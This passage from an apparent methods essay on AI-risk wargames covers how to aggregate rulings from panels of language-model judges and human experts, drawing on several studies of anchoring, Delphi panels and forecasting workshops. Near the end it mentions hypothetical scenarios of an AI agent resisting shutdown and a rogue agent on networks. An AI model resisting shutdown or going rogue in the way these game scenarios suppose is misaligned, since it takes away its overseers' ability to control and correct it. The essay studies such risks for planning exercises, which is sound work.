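| Gemini, judging freely | −0.31 | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Opus by plain request, judging freely | −0.14 | 287 | 38 | not measured |
| Panel of four | +0.09 | 279 | 40 | not measured |

The first column of figures is Epstein's measure of anchoring, the correlation between the odds a player claims and the total the judge requires. A judge who follows the player requires a lower total whenever the player claims better odds, which gives a correlation of −1. A correlation of 0 means the claimed odds don't predict the total. By this measure, the panel showed almost no anchoring, while the single judges ranged from −0.14 to −0.93.

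Most of that difference has little to do with the panel. The judges with the strongest correlations started from the rulebook's total, which comes directly from the player's claim. The judges who set their own totals, as the panel's members did, had correlations between −0.14 and −0.41. The −0.14 is for Opus's own rulings as a panel member, so combining them with three other judges' rulings changed the correlation by only 0.23.

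Even this comparison uses two different measures. For a single judge, Epstein correlates the claimed odds with the total before any bonus. The panel's total takes the bonuses into account, because he converts each member's ruling into a chance of success before combining them. He could avoid the problem by correlating the claimed odds with every adjudicator's final chance of success.

A correlation also can't distinguish anchoring from learning. To distinguish them, Epstein could show the judges the same actions with randomly altered odds, like the numbers on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. This would be much easier with software than with people, who would remember the actions.

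### Forty changed outcomes

The panel's rulings changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successes rose by only 8, so comparing overall success rates would miss most of these changes, each of which would have altered the story.

Some of the 40 changes are probably noise. When Epstein reran the single judges who set their own totals, about one outcome in seven changed. He counts half of that rate as noise when comparing a judge with the rulebook, because only the judge's ruling can vary. If the panel varied as much as the single judges, noise would account for 25 to 30 of its 40 changes. The median of four judges should vary less than one judge's ruling, but Epstein did not run the panel twice, so the size of the difference is unknown.

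How much a changed outcome matters depends on how many rulings affect it. In the original exercise, the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work in six of the nine games. With the panel's rulings, it did so in all nine. Only 15 rulings affect this result, and the number of games also changed, sometimes up and sometimes down, when the same single judge ruled a second time. The actors adopted a condition on releasing future agents in all nine games under both the rulebook and the panel, and that result depends on 190 rulings. Epstein recommends reporting the number of rulings behind each conclusion, which organisers of human exercises can also count from their notes.

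### What the judges' disagreement meant

Epstein found almost no correlation (0.02 across all the actions) between how much the four judges disagreed about an action's chance of success and whether the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's. He had expected the panel's rulings to be most fragile where its members disagreed most. He measured disagreement as the gap between the judges' highest and lowest estimates. The outcomes differed for 9.1 per cent of the actions with a gap under 15 percentage points and for 10.5 per cent of those with a gap over 35.

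His test shows only that disagreement among the judges did not predict disagreement with the rulebook, which is not a standard of truth. It can't establish his conclusion that the panel's disagreement doesn't help identify fragile rulings. To find out which rulings are fragile, he would have to run the panel again and see which ones change. His result therefore gives organisers of human panels no reason to stop recording the spread.

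The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did. Each judge reported how confident it was in its ruling, and Epstein counted anything below 40 per cent as unsure. In 1,511 individual rulings, the lowest confidence was 56 per cent and the average was 76. He can't tell whether a prompt that pressed the judges to consider abstaining would reveal real doubt or just make them comply.

Epstein measures both the median and the spread in chances of success, because totals on the die mean little without the bonuses. The average chance of success was almost the same with the panel (75.4 per cent) as under the rulebook (74.3 per cent). Totals alone would make the panel look much more lenient, because it required an average of 5.9, compared with 9.3 under the rulebook, but the rulebook also gave bonuses.

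The experiment can't show which adjudicator was right, because the actions have no correct answers and no human wargamers have ruled on them for comparison. Epstein proposes to have two wargamers judge 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings. The players followed a script, so nobody could react to a surprising result or try to impress a superior. All nine games use the same scenario and share much of their text. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy behind the exercise, which could profit if more people adopted these methods.

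### Language models as a Delphi panel

Epstein's four judges never saw each other's rulings. By contrast, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) let the members of each AI panel exchange estimates and reasons anonymously, as human experts do in the Delphi method. (A different Lorenz led the ETH Zurich experiment.) One language model played all five experts on each panel, with roles such as malware analyst and former intelligence officer.

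To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict AI agents' published success rates on cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time and showed the panel the rest. For the two leading models they tested, predicted and actual success rates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98, and the average errors were about 5 or 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

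These results don't show that the Delphi method works for language models, because the panels gave only one round of estimates. Accuracy also depended heavily on including the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of both the agents and the tests, the correlation with the truth fell to 0.30 on one set of tasks and below zero on the other two. The models seem to have relied on prior information about each agent's capabilities, which they would not have for a new kind of agent in an incident exercise.

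Lorenz and Fritz compared their panels with human experts on questions without known answers. An earlier study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two human panels how likely it was that someone would succeed in developing malware with help from an AI of a given ability. The human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel were only 5 points from those of one human panel, much closer than the other human panel's were. This may reflect the humans' uncertainty as much as the quality of the AI's estimates.

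The effect of feedback is more useful to organisers. In a study of ransomware risks, experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in their first estimates and by 0.5 points after feedback. The same expert played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Each panel used a single model, so its experts never saw another model's estimates. A panel's final estimates would therefore show five experts in almost complete agreement, although another model still gave different estimates. Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the differences between models as signs of uncertainty.

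Different models can still make the same mistake. One ransomware question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays. The briefing put the payment at $550,000 and the share of victims who pay at 30 per cent. In both panels, which used models from different developers, four of the five experts began by multiplying the two figures, which gives the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human experts' median. An organiser who tests an action's wording on several AI models before a game might catch such an ambiguity, but agreement among the models would not prove that the wording is clear.

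### Too few past cases

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered an AI system that would make AI research ten times faster. They had to estimate the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire such a system, assuming it first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, and the organisers tried to find one for this unprecedented event.

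The three-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol. Between their first and final estimates, participants saw everyone's figures and reasons under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies and discussed the question aloud. The mean estimate was 34 per cent overall, 28 per cent among forecasters and 40 per cent among policy experts. On average, participants put the range of reasonable answers at 11 to 61 per cent.

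The data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. Government-led projects accounted for 23 per cent of past AI developments, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies, 57 per cent of technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63 per cent of ambitious scientific projects and 78 per cent of very expensive projects. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five groups. Giving the groups equal weight produced an estimate of 59 per cent, with a range from 21 to 88 per cent.

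With base rates this far apart, a facilitator can't tell in which direction to extremize. They would raise the estimate of 34 per cent if the base rate were 23 per cent, but lower it if the base rate were 59 per cent.

Eight of the eleven participants said the data had led them to raise their estimates, but the changes were small. The first estimates predicted the final ones closely, with an R² of 0.9. The R² alone does not show that the changes were small, because it would be 1 even if everyone had raised their estimate by 20 points.

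The second round also helped uncover misunderstandings. Another question was whether the military or an intelligence agency would control the project, assuming that the government led one. Several participants overlooked this assumption at first, so their early answers were invalid. If a facilitator had rolled dice after a single vote, these answers would have counted like any others.

The organisers could also check whether participants understood the questions by comparing each person's overall estimate for a government-led project with the chances they gave for five forms it might take, such as a consortium of laboratories or a single private contractor. For ten of the eleven participants, the five chances added up to within one point of the overall estimate. The eleventh was eight points off. In a game about an AI incident, a facilitator could make the same check for one or two important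 actions by asking for the chance of each way the action might succeed.

### Two camps

Participants in exercises on AI risk often disagree about much more than the facts of the scenario. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and forecasters estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters, and their views did not converge much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, held a follow-up project in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and all eleven concerned participants were specialists in relevant fields. Over eight weeks they read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

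The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 0.10 per cent, and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to something outside the project, the growing attention that AI risk was getting from politicians and the public.

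Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a failure to listen does not explain their disagreement. They also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might bring them closer. One of the best, about tests of AI systems' autonomy, would close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. One person can reveal to the rest that a laboratory deletes its logs after thirty days, but neither starting point is that kind of information.

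The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the project doesn't show how much a typical group would converge. The disagreement also depended on the question. When asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30 per cent and the concerned group 40 per cent.

On the original question, the aggregation method and the choice of participants would determine the combined figure. If every participant had given their group's final median, the mean would be 10.1 per cent and the log-odds average 1.7 per cent. The median would be even more sensitive to the mix of participants. With eleven sceptics and ten concerned participants, it would be 0.12 per cent, and replacing one sceptic with a concerned participant would raise it to 20 per cent.

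Mouat's five-value deck could hide the disagreement completely. One group thought the catastrophe about 170 times as likely as the other did. But the deck's lowest card is 10 per cent, which someone who believed 20 per cent might also choose, so all 22 people could show the same card.

If two camps in a game disagree about a basic question, such as whether an AI agent can resist a shutdown, a single dice roll based on their average estimate will make the rest of the game follow one camp's assumption. The organisers would learn more by running the scenario twice, once on each assumption. They could then ask for private estimates of what governments and companies would achieve in each case.

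### People from the laboratories

The people who know most about an AI incident may work for the company that caused it. They often have high status among the participants, information that nobody else can check, and an employer with an interest in the result. In Burgman's workshops, organisers could compare reputation with accuracy because the questions had known answers. Organisers of an AI exercise can't run the same test on an engineer's private knowledge of how her laboratory monitors its agents.

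Outsiders have good reasons to defer to such an engineer. The players in RAND's exercises noted that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about a rogue agent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that people with access only to public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of what is happening.

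Confidentiality may prevent the engineer from telling the group why she expects a shutdown to fail, but she can still privately submit a low probability of success, provided the number itself reveals nothing confidential. Her knowledge then has a small effect on the combined odds. However, nobody can distinguish a low estimate based on secret knowledge from one intended to protect her employer.

It can also be hard to tell whether specialists' estimates reflect their expertise or the camp they belong to. In both the workshop and the institute's follow-up, the specialists gave higher estimates than the professional forecasters. They may have known more, or people who already worried about AI may have been more likely to become specialists. Recruitment adds to the problem, because the concerned participants came through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and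 from the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk.

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included some people with expert knowledge of AI, but the facilitators found most groups by word of mouth and describe them as socially clustered. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events. Even people who work for rival laboratories may therefore have the same friends, have read the same forecasts and make the same mistakes.
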